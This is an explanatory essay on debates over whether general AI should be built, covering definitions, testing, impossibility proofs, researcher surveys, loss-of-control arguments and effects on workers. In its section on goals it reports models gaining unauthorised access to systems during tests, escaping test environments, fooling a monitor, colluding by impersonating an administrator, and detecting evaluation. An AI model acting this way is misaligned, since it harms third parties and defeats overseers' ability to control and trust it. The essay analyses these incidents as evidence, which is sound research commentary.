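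Very small groups can miss common opinions entirely. Independent Center's *What Does Main Street Really Think About AI?* (2026) reports video conversations with 15 politically independent Americans. Suppose that one person in ten holds a certain view. The chance that 15 randomly chosen people include nobody who holds it is

$$0.9^{15} \approx 0.21$$

or about one in five. A group of this size can reveal a reason that a pollster had not thought of, and a larger random sample can then show how many people share it.

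## Is general AI the wrong goal for research?

The public's objections to AI are mostly about jobs, skills and control. Some researchers think general AI is a bad goal for research, and would think so even if it never harmed anyone. Several say nobody has defined it well enough to pursue it scientifically or to test the result. Others say machines cannot reach it, or that reaching it would change little. The models of late 2026 have made it harder to defend the claim that general AI is impossible. The complaints about vague aims and weak testing have held up better, because a system can become very capable without anyone agreeing on what it is for.

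### Can anyone test a system meant to do everything?

Engineers usually show that a product is safe by stating what it is for and where people will use it, then testing it under those conditions. In "The TESCREAL bundle" (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres argue that nobody can do this for AGI. As *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* summarises the point, it is hard to test a system under "standard operating conditions" if its makers advertise it as a "universal algorithm for learning and acting in any environment". According to Jaiswal's summary in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2025), Gebru and Torres want researchers to build systems with a well-defined scope instead.

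The tests proposed for general AI have little in common. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* reports that in 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky expected machines to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. A later proposal, the "coffee test", requires a machine to make coffee in a stranger's home. A model with no body would fail that test no matter how well it proved theorems, but it could still count as AGI under Google's definition, which covers only cognitive tasks.

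One reply is that developers can test a general system one use at a time. A hospital can check how well a model reads scans without testing its unrelated abilities. Nobody tests doctors in every possible situation either. Examiners test a sample of what doctors know, and senior colleagues supervise their work.

Sampling works for doctors because examiners can predict fairly well how people who pass will behave elsewhere. AI models are less predictable. Rediff's *AGI Dream 'Meaningless'* (2026) reports that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, describes their intelligence as "jagged", meaning very strong at some things and weak at others. A good result on one task is therefore weaker evidence of how a model will do on a similar one. Testing the intended uses also reveals little about unintended behaviour, such as the sandbox escape that led OpenAI to pause training in September 2026. So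 Gebru and Torres are right that nobody can test a general system completely, and testing gets harder as a system takes on more tasks. But incomplete tests can still show that a system is unfit for a particular job.

People who do fear catastrophe have come to a similar view of the term. At a Federation of American Scientists (2026) workshop on the global risks of AGI, participants said that definitions based on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) were a poor guide to strategic risk. They preferred to ask about particular abilities, such as automating much of research and development or working unsupervised for long periods. Because researchers can test for these abilities, this approach largely answers the charge that the danger is undefined, but it no longer measures general AI.

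### Does it matter where the goal came from?

Gebru and Torres also ask why companies pursue something so hard to specify. They attribute it to seven movements whose initials make up "TESCREAL": transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Most of these movements hope that technology will transform humanity, or care greatly about the distant future. DAIR, the institute that Gebru founded, says on its page *The TESCREAL Bundle* that the values behind much of the AGI project are rooted in the Anglo-American eugenics tradition.

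Transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to move beyond human limits, links eugenics to AI research. Its connection to eugenics is real, since the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word in 1957, was also a leading British eugenicist. Its connection to AI research is looser. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues trace the ambition to match human intelligence to a 1955 research proposal by John McCarthy and others, which predates Huxley's essay and most of the seven movements. Those movements may help to explain why founders and investors revived this older research goal in this century.

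The seven movements also include people with opposite goals, such as effective altruists who work for AI companies and others who campaign to stop them. Gebru and Torres hold that the movement uses the threat of human extinction to justify expensive or harmful projects, according to a Wikipedia article copied to Kris Yotam's wiki. The AI researchers' association AAAI (2025) discusses a similar suspicion about AI companies in a report on the future of the field, and asks whether a company really benefits from the idea that its technology will end humanity.

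Even if the history were as Gebru and Torres describe it, it would not settle whether general AI is worth building. Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics" and also developed statistical correlation, which researchers of every political persuasion now use. An idea's origin matters when the old values still influence decisions, such as whose abilities count as intelligence, but the evidence for that influence has to come from the present. A model that is biased against disabled people is objectionable whatever ideas influenced its makers. The eugenics argument is therefore a good reason to look for such bias, but only a weak reason to reject general AI as a goal.

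### Six traps

Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues made a broader case at a leading machine-learning conference in 2025. They described six traps in how AI researchers choose their goals, and argued that talk of AGI makes each one worse.

They call the first the "illusion of consensus". When everyone says "AGI", people assume that they share a goal even if they mean quite different things. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object that the shared word hides this disagreement. They think disagreement itself can be useful, as when arguments about the meaning of privacy help the concept adapt to new technology.

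The second trap is "supercharging bad science". If researchers have not said what they are looking for, almost any result can look like progress towards it. One team took a model's ability to link objects with their visual context as evidence of "imagination", without showing that this resembled human imagination. Researchers can also find something interesting while exploring their data, then present it as if they had set out to test it.

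"Presuming value-neutrality" means treating a political or ethical choice as a technical one. Any definition of intelligence, like any definition of health, involves a judgement about which abilities are desirable. OpenAI's definition of AGI counts only economically valuable work, so looking after a sick parent at home might not count.

In a "goal lottery", luck or money decides what researchers work on. Deep learning took off in the 2010s partly because suitable chips happened to be available. Today researchers aim for the highest benchmark scores because they bring prestige and funding, even though the scores are often poor predictors of real-world performance.

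"Generality debt" means relying on a system's flexibility to put off deciding what the system is for. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues list eight meanings of "general", including the variety of tasks a system performs and its ability to handle data unlike anything in its training. A developer who puts off choosing among them has to do it later, when it takes more effort.

The last trap, "normalized exclusion", concerns who sets the goal. Users, specialists in other fields and universities without enormous computers have little say. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite reports that OpenAI and Microsoft had privately agreed to define AGI as systems able to generate at least 100 billion dollars in profits. That definition suits the two companies, but other people might not recognise what it describes as intelligence.

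They recommend many specific goals instead of one, with computing power spread more evenly among them and more kinds of people involved in choosing them. If researchers insist on an overall aim, they suggest supporting and benefiting human beings. This is at least as vague as general AI, but they argue that good methods already exist for finding out whether a technology meets the needs of, say, patients or customers.

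They also consider whether a better definition of AGI, such as the scale of capability and breadth that Meredith Morris and colleagues proposed, would solve the problem. They admit they can't rule this out, but they think people now attach so much hope and fear to the term that careful definitions will not control its use. They also think a single goal would still crowd out others.

The case for spreading resources more evenly looks weaker than it did in early 2025. Companies concentrated their money on general-purpose models, which became useful for software, office work and science without anyone specifying each use in advance. A more even distribution might have produced less. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point out that the field neglected deep learning for decades for reasons that proved mistaken. That is a good argument for continuing to support unpopular approaches, but it also shows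 that an even spread is not always right, since deep learning deserved far more than it got.

Their criticism of testing has held up better. In October 2026, Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, reviewed evidence that prominent benchmarks are unreliable because the questions leak into training data, the tests contain flaws and developers tune their models to them. But leaked answers cannot explain how AI solved famous open problems in mathematics in 2026, because those problems had no known answers. Bad benchmarks can exaggerate what AI can do, but much of the ability is real. However, a model's success in mathematics is little evidence that it gives sound legal advice, so the demand for specific goals and tests is still justified.

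### A proof that machines cannot learn to be human-like

Some critics go further and say that general AI is out of reach. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues make the most precise version of this argument in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024). They accept that human thought may be a form of computation, but argue that no practical method could learn it from examples of human behaviour.

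They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has every advantage. Her data consist of situations paired with things that people might do in them, and contain no errors. She may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. She has to find a program, no larger than her computer's memory allows, that behaves in a human-like way slightly more often than chance:

$$\Pr[A(s) \in B_s] \ge \frac{|B_s|}{|B|} + \epsilon(n)$$

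Here $A(s)$ is what the program does in situation $s$, $B_s$ is the set of things a person might do there, and $B$ is the set of all possible behaviours. If there are 100 possible behaviours and people might choose any of 5, a random guess is human-like 5% of the time. The program has to beat 5% by a margin $\epsilon(n)$, which may shrink as the complexity of the situations, $n$, grows, but not too fast. Dr Ingenia doesn't need to succeed every time, as long as her chance of success is not negligible.

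According to the "Ingenia Theorem", this task is intractable. Small cases may be solvable, but the time and data needed become astronomical as situations approach real-life complexity. The proof uses a problem that the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had already shown to be intractable. A solver receives pairs of inputs and outputs, with a guarantee that either some short program predicts the outputs perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. The solver must determine which is true.

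Suppose Dr Ingenia had a fast learning method. The solver could give it the puzzle's data and try the resulting program on fresh examples. If the program beat chance, a perfect program must exist, and if it did not, there was nothing to learn. The method would thus solve the puzzle quickly, which contradicts Hirahara's result, so no such method exists. (Like most results of this kind, it rests on the unproved but widely held assumption that there is no fast way to solve the hardest problems in a class called NP.)

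Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy", which seems human-like only until someone tests it properly. They add that performance "cannot scale up".

*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) identifies a gap in the argument. The proof requires a method that can learn from any data a computer could efficiently generate, including data with no connection to people. Dr Ingenia only needs a method that works on human behaviour, which is highly structured. Human chess moves, for instance, follow the rules of chess. Her method could therefore work for her purpose even if it failed completely on Hirahara's puzzle.

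To show the flaw in the proof, Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Every step stays the same, so the proof would also show that machines cannot learn to label those photographs, which they learned to do in 2012. The same reasoning would even rule out learning to tell dark pictures from light ones.

Repairing the proof would require a mathematical definition of "human-like" and a way to deal with inductive biases, the built-in tendencies that make a learning method good at finding certain kinds of pattern. Finding some human behaviour that really is unlearnable, such as encrypting messages with a secret key, might not help, because a machine that can't guess a secret code doesn't seem any less intelligent. Guerzhoy claims only that nobody has proved machines can't learn human-like intelligence. His objection seems decisive against the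 proof in its present form.

The achievements of 2026 do not directly refute the theorem, because it concerns imitating people, and solving a problem that no mathematician could solve is hardly imitation. They do make the theorem less relevant to AGI as OpenAI defines it, which requires a system to outperform people, not resemble them. Ordinary chatbots are a more direct problem for the theorem, because writing is human behaviour and language models predict how a piece of human writing continues far better than chance, even after long and complicated passages. Van Rooij and colleagues can reply that the models still differ from people in careful tests, and they may well be right, but Dr Ingenia only had to do slightly better than chance.

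Landgrebe and Smith argue for impossibility on different grounds. They hold that human beings are complex systems whose behaviour no mathematical model can capture, and that machines therefore cannot act intelligently in open-ended environments, where the past is a poor guide to the future. That would follow only if a machine had to model people to do what they do, but engineers built aircraft without modelling birds in detail. The chapter on robots in AAAI's report finds no intrinsic obstacle so far to intelligent machines that act in the physical world at a human level. Landgrebe and Smith are more convincing when they argue that most of AI's successes have come in tidy settings. A nurse on a busy ward works without the clear rules and quick feedback of a software task.

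### Would general AI be a milestone?

In AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone*, published in May 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the arrival of general AI would be a non-event, though they do not say it is impossible. They contrast it with the atomic bomb, whose first explosion left no doubt that the Manhattan Project had succeeded, and which changed world politics at once. They say that no particular level of ability marks a turning point in AI, and that the economic effects will arrive over decades, as they did with electricity, because companies have to develop products, retrain staff and reorganise their work.

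They find a fault in every kind of definition of general AI. OpenAI's definition describes the world as much as the system, since whether AI can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether people let it experiment on patients. Definitions that require real understanding are hard to apply, because researchers cannot easily see what goes on inside a model. Definitions based on test scores encourage developers to raise the scores without making anything useful.

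Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability, which is what a system can do, from power, which is what its surroundings allow it to change. People decide how much power to give a system, so they could keep even a very capable one as a supervised tool.

OpenAI and Microsoft seem to have found AGI an awkward milestone too. The blogger natlikethat writes in *Why there is no AGI* that their 2019 agreement let OpenAI's board declare that it had achieved AGI and then withdraw Microsoft's rights to its technology. In April 2026 the companies replaced that clause with a fixed date in 2032. The change supports the view that the term is too vague for planning. But the original clause also shows that Narayanan and Kapoor went too far in calling a declaration of AGI meaningless for business, because for years OpenAI could have used one to end Microsoft's rights.

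Some of their evidence has become dated. In 2025 they noted that nobody had released a useful agent for booking travel, but by August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg was describing an agent that ordered his baking ingredients. Their main forecast covers decades, so eighteen months of progress can't confirm or refute it.

They make one exception, for the possibility that AI might learn to improve itself with few limits and so suddenly speed up AI research. They want early warning systems for this, and point out that a system could have this ability without being AGI, or the reverse. Since Anthropic and OpenAI are both trying to automate AI research, self-improvement looks like a more useful and more specific milestone than general AI.

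### What AI researchers told AAAI

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) quotes two results from a survey of researchers for AAAI's 2025 report. Some 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. The survey also found that 77% prioritised designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over pursuing AGI directly, while 23% favoured the direct pursuit.

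The second result suggests that few researchers see AGI as urgent enough to come before everything else. It does not mean that three quarters of them reject the goal, since someone who chose the first option may still want general AI as long as its developers keep the risks acceptable.

The survey had 475 respondents, of whom 67% worked mainly in academia and about 20% were students. Respondents could choose which topics to answer. Just over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered the ones on robots. If about half answered the questions on AGI, the AGI results come from about 240 people with a particular interest in the subject.

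It is hard to say whether the 76% were wrong. The models of late 2026 would meet some definitions of AGI and not others. Developers have increased scale but also changed their methods, for example by training models to use tools, so even an undisputed AGI would not prove that scaling alone was enough.

O'Donovan and colleagues ran a much larger survey, of 4,260 AI researchers, in the summer of 2024. Asked for their biggest worry about AI, 3% named existential risk, 4% alignment and control, 5% hype, and 11% malicious use. Only about 5% of those invited completed the survey, and opinions may have changed since. But most researchers who were uneasy about AI in 2024 were evidently worried mainly about something other than extinction.

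AAAI also asked about halting AGI research until researchers can fully control such systems. RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* reports that a notable minority supported a halt, while the majority either opposed one or thought nobody could enforce it. Since 77% put a good balance of risks and benefits ahead of AGI, many researchers must have wanted the field to prioritize other goals without calling for a halt.

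## Is general AI too dangerous to build?

The best-known safety argument against general AI is that people could lose control of a very capable system and never get it back. It has four premises:

1. Companies can build AI systems that far exceed people at most mental work.
2. Developers cannot yet reliably give a system the goals they intend, or check what goals it has.
3. A very capable system with the wrong goals could do irreversible harm.
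4. Competition will not leave enough time to solve these problems.

People who accept all four conclude that companies should give up the goal, or that governments should forbid it until developers meet certain conditions.

The main worry about general AI is that it could lead to superintelligence, because a system as good as skilled AI researchers could help to build a much more capable one. Someone who expects that step to take a century could accept most of the argument and still be relaxed about general AI.

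### Near certainty and a 1% chance

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue most confidently that general AI is too dangerous to build, in *If anyone builds it, everyone dies* (2025). Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, and Soares is its president. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they think losing control is the default outcome of building superhuman AI. They expect a superintelligence to defeat humanity as easily as modern chess programs beat the best human players. They mean the title almost literally, at least for systems built with anything like today's methods.

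Yoshua Bengio used to dismiss the catastrophic risks of AI. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he recalls thinking that human-level AI was decades to centuries away, and that it would probably work so differently from current systems that nobody could design safety measures for it yet. He grew more concerned after ChatGPT came out. Fortune (2026) reports that three years ago he felt "desperate" because he had no idea how to fix the problem, and that he is now more optimistic because he sees a technical solution, an AI with no goals of its own.

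Even so, Yoshua Bengio warned in May 2026 that humanity risks extinction within ten years (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines*). In an interview published the same month, he said that "even a 1% chance of something going really, really bad" was unacceptable (80,000 Hours, 2026, *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence*).

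Bengio's standard requires much less confidence in the premises. Suppose someone gives each premise a probability of one in three, assuming that the ones before it are true. The probability of all four is

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^4 \approx 0.012$$

or just over 1%, which is already too high for Bengio. To be 96% sure, a person would have to be 99% sure of each premise. A review in Lawfare objects that Yudkowsky and Soares have not settled how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would defeat humanity, or what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. These doubts are a serious problem for near certainty, but not for Bengio, who only needs the danger to be a real possibility.

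They also want different remedies. Yudkowsky called in 2023 for an international ban on large training runs, and the book argues for a worldwide halt. Bengio wants researchers to try several technical approaches at once. In *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk* (2025), he also wants the world to manage advanced AI as a public good, because he fears concentrated power and destructive misuse as well as loss of control.

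### Can companies build systems that far exceed people?

The computer scientist Cal Newport says nobody knows how to build superintelligence or whether it is possible. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026), he accuses AI companies of avoiding this problem by claiming their models will work out the missing steps themselves.

AI already speeds up AI research. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores improved as much in the past year as they previously would have in two, and attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. On those figures, Anthropic would have made about 1.2 years' progress without the assistance, so AI made its progress about 1.7 times as fast. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, points out that Anthropic commissioned the report and redacted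 the most useful evidence, and that METR called its estimate very uncertain.

Faster AI research may not lead to superintelligence. Narayanan (2026) argues in *What will be left for us to work on?* that AI is much better at tasks with checkable answers than at tasks that require judgement. He adds that some tasks, such as forecasting the weather precisely a year ahead, have limits that no amount of intelligence can overcome. The mathematical breakthroughs of 2026 fit his distinction, since proofs are checkable. But breaking into a computer also has a checkable result, and a system could be hard to control without overcoming these limits or being better than people at everything.

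*The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) separates three predictions that people often treat as one: that AI will soon automate most AI research, that this will quickly produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence will then rapidly transform the world. The loss-of-control argument does not depend on the third, and even the first two mainly affect how much time people have to prepare.

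### Can developers choose and check an AI system's goals?

Developers train a model by adjusting billions of numbers until its behaviour scores well, rather than writing its goals into code. Different goals could produce the same good behaviour during training. Bengio told the World Economic Forum that this is like raising a tiger cub without knowing whether the adult will be friendly.

In 2026, AI companies disclosed several cases of models acting in ways the companies had not intended. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how its Claude models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during security tests, and mentions that OpenAI's models had also broken out of a test environment. Anthropic later found a fourth incident in transcripts that its first search had missed. A much wider search of about 481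 million transcripts found no others as severe. Testers had told the Claude models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected.

Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had kept stating that everything was simulated. After investigating further, it concluded that the models' reasoning was biased, since they explained away evidence that the systems were real, and that they had recklessly continued the task even when this could cause harm. For the worst incident, researchers replayed parts of the test with clearer signs that the targets were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but generally attacked anyway, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

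These incidents strongly support the premise that developers cannot reliably set or check a model's goals. Anthropic's pre-release tests had not warned of misalignment this severe. A new monitor that the company tried on the worst case missed it, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the targets as simulated. Testing may get harder still. Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* reports that this year's International AI Safety Report, which Bengio led, warns that models increasingly detect when people are studying them.

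But the incidents are weak evidence of whether an AI would try to take power. Anthropic found no hidden goals, no attempts to evade oversight and no cooperation between models. The models were trying too hard to finish the exercise they had been given. Anthropic has an interest in a mild verdict, but it has asked METR to investigate independently. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* rates this summer's incidents as Level 2 on a scale from 0 to 4. In another case, OpenAI's agents did cooperate. Moody's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) reports that they used an old wiki as a message board to solve tasks together and impersonated its administrator. Moody still considers "rogue" misleading for such behaviour because it treats software as a person.

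Some researchers expect alignment to improve as models become more capable, and there is also evidence for this. When Anthropic recreated one kind of test, the model from the worst incident was willing to cause severe harm about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Biased reasoning has generally declined across the company's models, and more alignment training reduced it further. In *What Happens When AI Aligns Itself?*, Naam (2026) let models edit the documents that set out their guiding principles, and every model added rules to be more honest and to protect people from harm.

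But a model that writes good rules may still break them. Anthropic reports that one of its models justified fixing prices in a simulated business after describing the practice as unethical. A 30% failure rate is also still very high. If developers give newer models more powerful tools and run them far more often, the total harm could rise even as the failure rate falls.

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) argues that Yudkowsky and Soares's predictions cannot be tested. All three writers work at Mechanize, an AI company, so they have an interest in the question. Their criticism is partly fair. If bad behaviour confirms the theory and good behaviour counts as pretence, no test result could refute it. But researchers can test whether harmful behaviour becomes rarer as models improve, and Anthropic's results so far mostly favour the optimists. Researchers can't,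 however, safely test how a system would behave once it was powerful enough to resist correction.

### Could a system with the wrong goals do irreversible harm?

Engineers made aircraft safe partly by studying crashes. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this method fails for superintelligence, because nobody would survive the first serious accident to learn from it. Before then, developers can learn only from weaker systems, and those lessons may not apply to a superintelligence.

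Narayanan and Kapoor give the fullest reply in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. Since they think people decide how much power an AI system gets, they want institutions to limit that power instead of relying on the system's goals. Companies can give each system only the access it needs, monitor what it does, and install circuit breakers that stop it automatically when it crosses a safety threshold. They also expect businesses to test systems on minor tasks before trusting them with important ones, so a robot that stole paperclips because its owner had asked for them "as quickly as possible" would not be given more important work.

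"AI as Normal Technology" argues that chess is a misleading guide to what AI could do, because speed of calculation matters far more in chess than in most of life. It predicts that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting elections or persuading people to act against their own interests. Humanity would also have AI systems on its side, unlike a chess champion playing alone.

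The incidents of 2026 support part of this reply. Anthropic says that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented all of them, and that its new live monitors reliably catch such behaviour. But Narayanan and Kapoor expect earlier tests to expose a badly behaved system, and Anthropic's tests did not. They also think the risks come mainly from how people deploy AI, whereas these models did harm during testing, before anyone had trusted them with anything important.

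*AI is not normal technology* also objects that a gradual impact would not show that AI is like earlier technologies. Electricity spread slowly too, but an AI system might try to get around its safety controls, which no power station has ever done.

None of this shows that a misaligned system would be catastrophic. 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* lists a critique by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith about how human-like an AI's motivations need to be for it to be safe. An AI with slightly wrong goals might waste money or flatter its users without trying to escape control. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the risk may be zero and further research could show whether it is. Their view is reasonable, but it is also a reason to do that research before building the system.

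### Will competition leave enough time?

Sinha (2026) reports in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* that President Trump told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins 'super intelligence', wins". Jack Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, one of the companies in the race, thinks slowing down would probably be good, but writes in *Import AI 458* that development will continue at breakneck speed without global coordination. Companies also have a huge commercial incentive to build agents, according to Bengio (2025) in *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, because an AI needs long-term planning to replace many workers.

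Bengio told 80,000 Hours that it was absurd to race to have untrustworthy models design their successors. Critics say his own, safer design may arrive too late to matter, which lends some support to his concern about the race.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer that governments have stopped races like this before. Steamboat and meatpacking companies cut corners on safety until regulation made them bear the costs. Among self-driving car companies, the cautious Waymo pulled ahead while its more aggressive rival, Cruise, lost its licence. They also see no clear reason for countries to race, since careless use of AI causes accidents mainly at home.

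These examples are encouraging for ordinary accidents but less so for loss of control, because an escaped system would not stay in the country that built it, and regulators usually wrote the earlier rules after many people had died. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their analysis, where the pressure to keep up with a rival may be strongest.

### What would waiting cost?

Some supporters of rapid development argue that delay kills people, because patients die while waiting for cures that advanced AI would have found. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose, very generously, that superintelligence would prevent every death from the day it arrived. A one-year delay would then cost 60 million lives, while extinction would kill all 8.2 billion people now alive:

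$$\frac{60 \text{ million}}{8{,}200 \text{ million}} \approx 0.7\%$$

On this assumption, a year's delay saves more lives than it loses if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than 0.7 percentage points. Someone who put the risk at 1% and thought that waiting would remove it completely should accept a delay of about 16 months. If superintelligence would prevent only one death in ten, the same person should accept a delay of almost 14 years. Counting future generations would justify waiting much longer.

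The second assumption is probably closer to the truth. Narayanan points out that clinical trials often need thousands of people and take 10 to 15 years, which faster thinking in the laboratory cannot shorten. If trials are the bottleneck, many of the new drugs would have to wait to be tested. Still, the calculation is a problem for anyone who wants an indefinite ban but thinks the danger is small. It also gives no reason to wait if the delay would not make AI safer.

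### Never, not yet or more slowly

The loss-of-control argument doesn't easily justify a permanent ban. Even Yudkowsky and Soares base their case on present methods, so a much better understanding of AI could in principle change their answer. To rule out superintelligence forever, a person would have to either believe that nobody could ever verify its goals or object to it for reasons other than safety.

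A more natural conclusion is that general AI should be built only after it is proven safe. The Statement on Superintelligence, a public appeal from October 2025, calls for a prohibition until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that development will be safe. But it is hard to decide what would count as proof. Mathematicians can prove that a program meets an exact specification, but nobody has an exact specification of "does not harm people". A long record of good behaviour is weaker evidence if models can tell when someone is testing them. Without an agreed standard, the ban might never end, or it might end as soon as a company said it was satisfied.

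Building more slowly makes sense if the main problem is time and safety research can use the extra time well. Anthropic supports a coordinated slowdown that outsiders can verify. Reece (2026), in *Today's AI safety posts*, quotes a promise by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the company will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable models. That is a short time to study a new model. Anthropic took more than a month after disclosing its incidents to conclude that they were misalignment rather than mere operational failures, and METR's investigation will take at least eight weeks.

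Narayanan and Kapoor oppose a ban partly because they think it would fail. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, they note that nuclear controls work because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. They see no such bottleneck for AI, whose core techniques are well known, and say rivals can match the best models within months. Governments would therefore need ever more control over what people may research and publish. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather strengthen society's defences, for example by helping hospitals and power grids resist cyberattacks.

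That essay is mostly about criminals and hostile states misusing AI, and it is less convincing as an objection to a ban on superintelligence. The gap of a few months measures how quickly followers catch up with a system that already exists. If the leading companies stopped, the followers would have nothing new to copy. Training the most capable models also takes huge numbers of specialised chips, which inspectors could monitor more easily than copies of a finished model. But Narayanan and Kapoor warn that a single breakthrough could make training much cheaper, and the longer a ban lasted, the more likely such a breakthrough would be.

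## Would general AI be wrong even if it worked as intended?

Even if developers solved the problem of control, so that every general AI system did exactly what its owners asked, some objections would remain. Most people might lose the work that gives them an income and some political influence. Machines might take over tasks that only a person should do. A few companies would also have made these changes without asking anyone.

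### Machines that replace workers and machines that help them

Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson (2022) explains in *The Turing Trap* how machines that imitate people could leave workers powerless. He named the trap after Alan Turing, who proposed in 1950 to test a machine by whether it could pass for a human in conversation.

The argument is that employers no longer need workers whose jobs a machine can do, so those workers can't demand much pay. When a machine instead lets workers do something new, the employer needs both, and the workers can insist on a share of the extra value. Machines that imitate workers therefore move income from workers to the machines' owners, who can turn their wealth into political influence. This is a trap because workers who want to change the rules then have nothing left to bargain with.

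Putting knowledge into software makes the problem worse. Most useful knowledge used to be in people's heads, where nobody else could own it, and no one person could know enough to run a business. Once the knowledge is in software, a company can own it, copy it and collect it in one place.

Brynjolfsson thinks three groups find the trap tempting. Researchers find it easier to copy a human ability than to invent a new one. Managers find it simpler to replace a worker with a machine than to redesign the business. Governments tax wages more heavily than capital. In 2021 the top US federal rate was 37% on wages and 20% on long-term capital gains.

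He also argues that imitation produces less value in the long run. If engineers had automated every job in ancient Greece, the Greeks would have had plenty of leisure, clay pots and horse-drawn carts, but no modern medicine.

### One task, two tools

In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) imagine several AI tools for aircraft mechanics. One gives such detailed instructions that "any kid with a screwdriver" can maintain a plane. Another helps trained mechanics diagnose faults but is of little use to anyone without training.

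Some invented figures show how the two tools could affect pay. A trained mechanic inspects four engines a day. Each inspection is worth $100 to the airline, and the mechanic and the airline split the $400 equally. Either tool doubles the number of inspections. With the first tool, the airline can hire an untrained person for $120 a day to do the same work.

| | Before | Task automated | Task assisted |
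|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections a day | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| Total value | $400 | $800 | $800 |
| Possible replacement for the mechanic | None | Untrained worker at $120 | None |
| Mechanic's pay | $200 | $120 | $400 |
| Left for the airline | $200 | $680 | $400 |

The tools are equally productive, but one cuts the mechanic's pay by 40% and the other doubles it. If robots later did the physical work for $10 a day, the mechanic could charge no more than that.

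Assistance doesn't guarantee higher pay, though. If the extra inspections pushed the value of each one down to $40, eight would be worth $320. The mechanic's half would be $160, less than before the tool arrived. Passengers might gain from cheaper flights.

For this reason, Acemoglu and his co-authors do not count every helpful tool as good for workers. They sort technologies into five kinds. Tools that speed up a worker's existing tasks and better versions of existing machines both have uncertain effects on pay. Automation makes existing expertise less valuable. "Expertise-leveling" tools let less trained people do jobs that used to require more training, which helps newcomers and hurts those already in the job. Only technologies that create new tasks for people are reliably "pro-worker". Fibre-optic cables, for instance, gave electricians something new to install.

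New tasks have been an important source of jobs. More than six in ten Americans working in 2018 had specialties that did not exist in 1940. Acemoglu and colleagues think companies now invest too little in creating such tasks, partly because an "ideological vision" of AGI as the highest aim dominates the AI field.

The economist Joshua Gans objects that their definition of "pro-worker" contradicts itself. Expertise pays well because it is scarce, so a tool that gives more people expertise tends to lower its value. Universal education made literacy less valuable to the few who already had it, and nobody calls schools anti-worker. Gans is right that a fall in the price of expertise can be good for most people. But schooling left people with a skill that employers still needed, which the screwdriver tool would not do.

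### Would new jobs appear again?

Earlier machines were followed by new kinds of work for people, and those who expect AI to be similar can cite that history. It is much less reassuring about general AI, because people got the new jobs when machines could not do them. A system that can do most kinds of mental work could probably learn the new jobs too.

Economists reply that people can find work even if machines are better at everything. If a machine's time is scarce, its owner will use it for the most valuable work and pay people to do the rest. In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei accepts this for the short term. But *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) shows that he expects AI to become so cheap and broadly effective that the argument eventually fails. OpenAI's Sam Altman has likewise written that the price of labour "will fall toward zero".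 Two of the people trying hardest to build general AI thus agree with its critics about what it could do to wages. A chart by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, puts both men among "the alarmed" in the debate over jobs.

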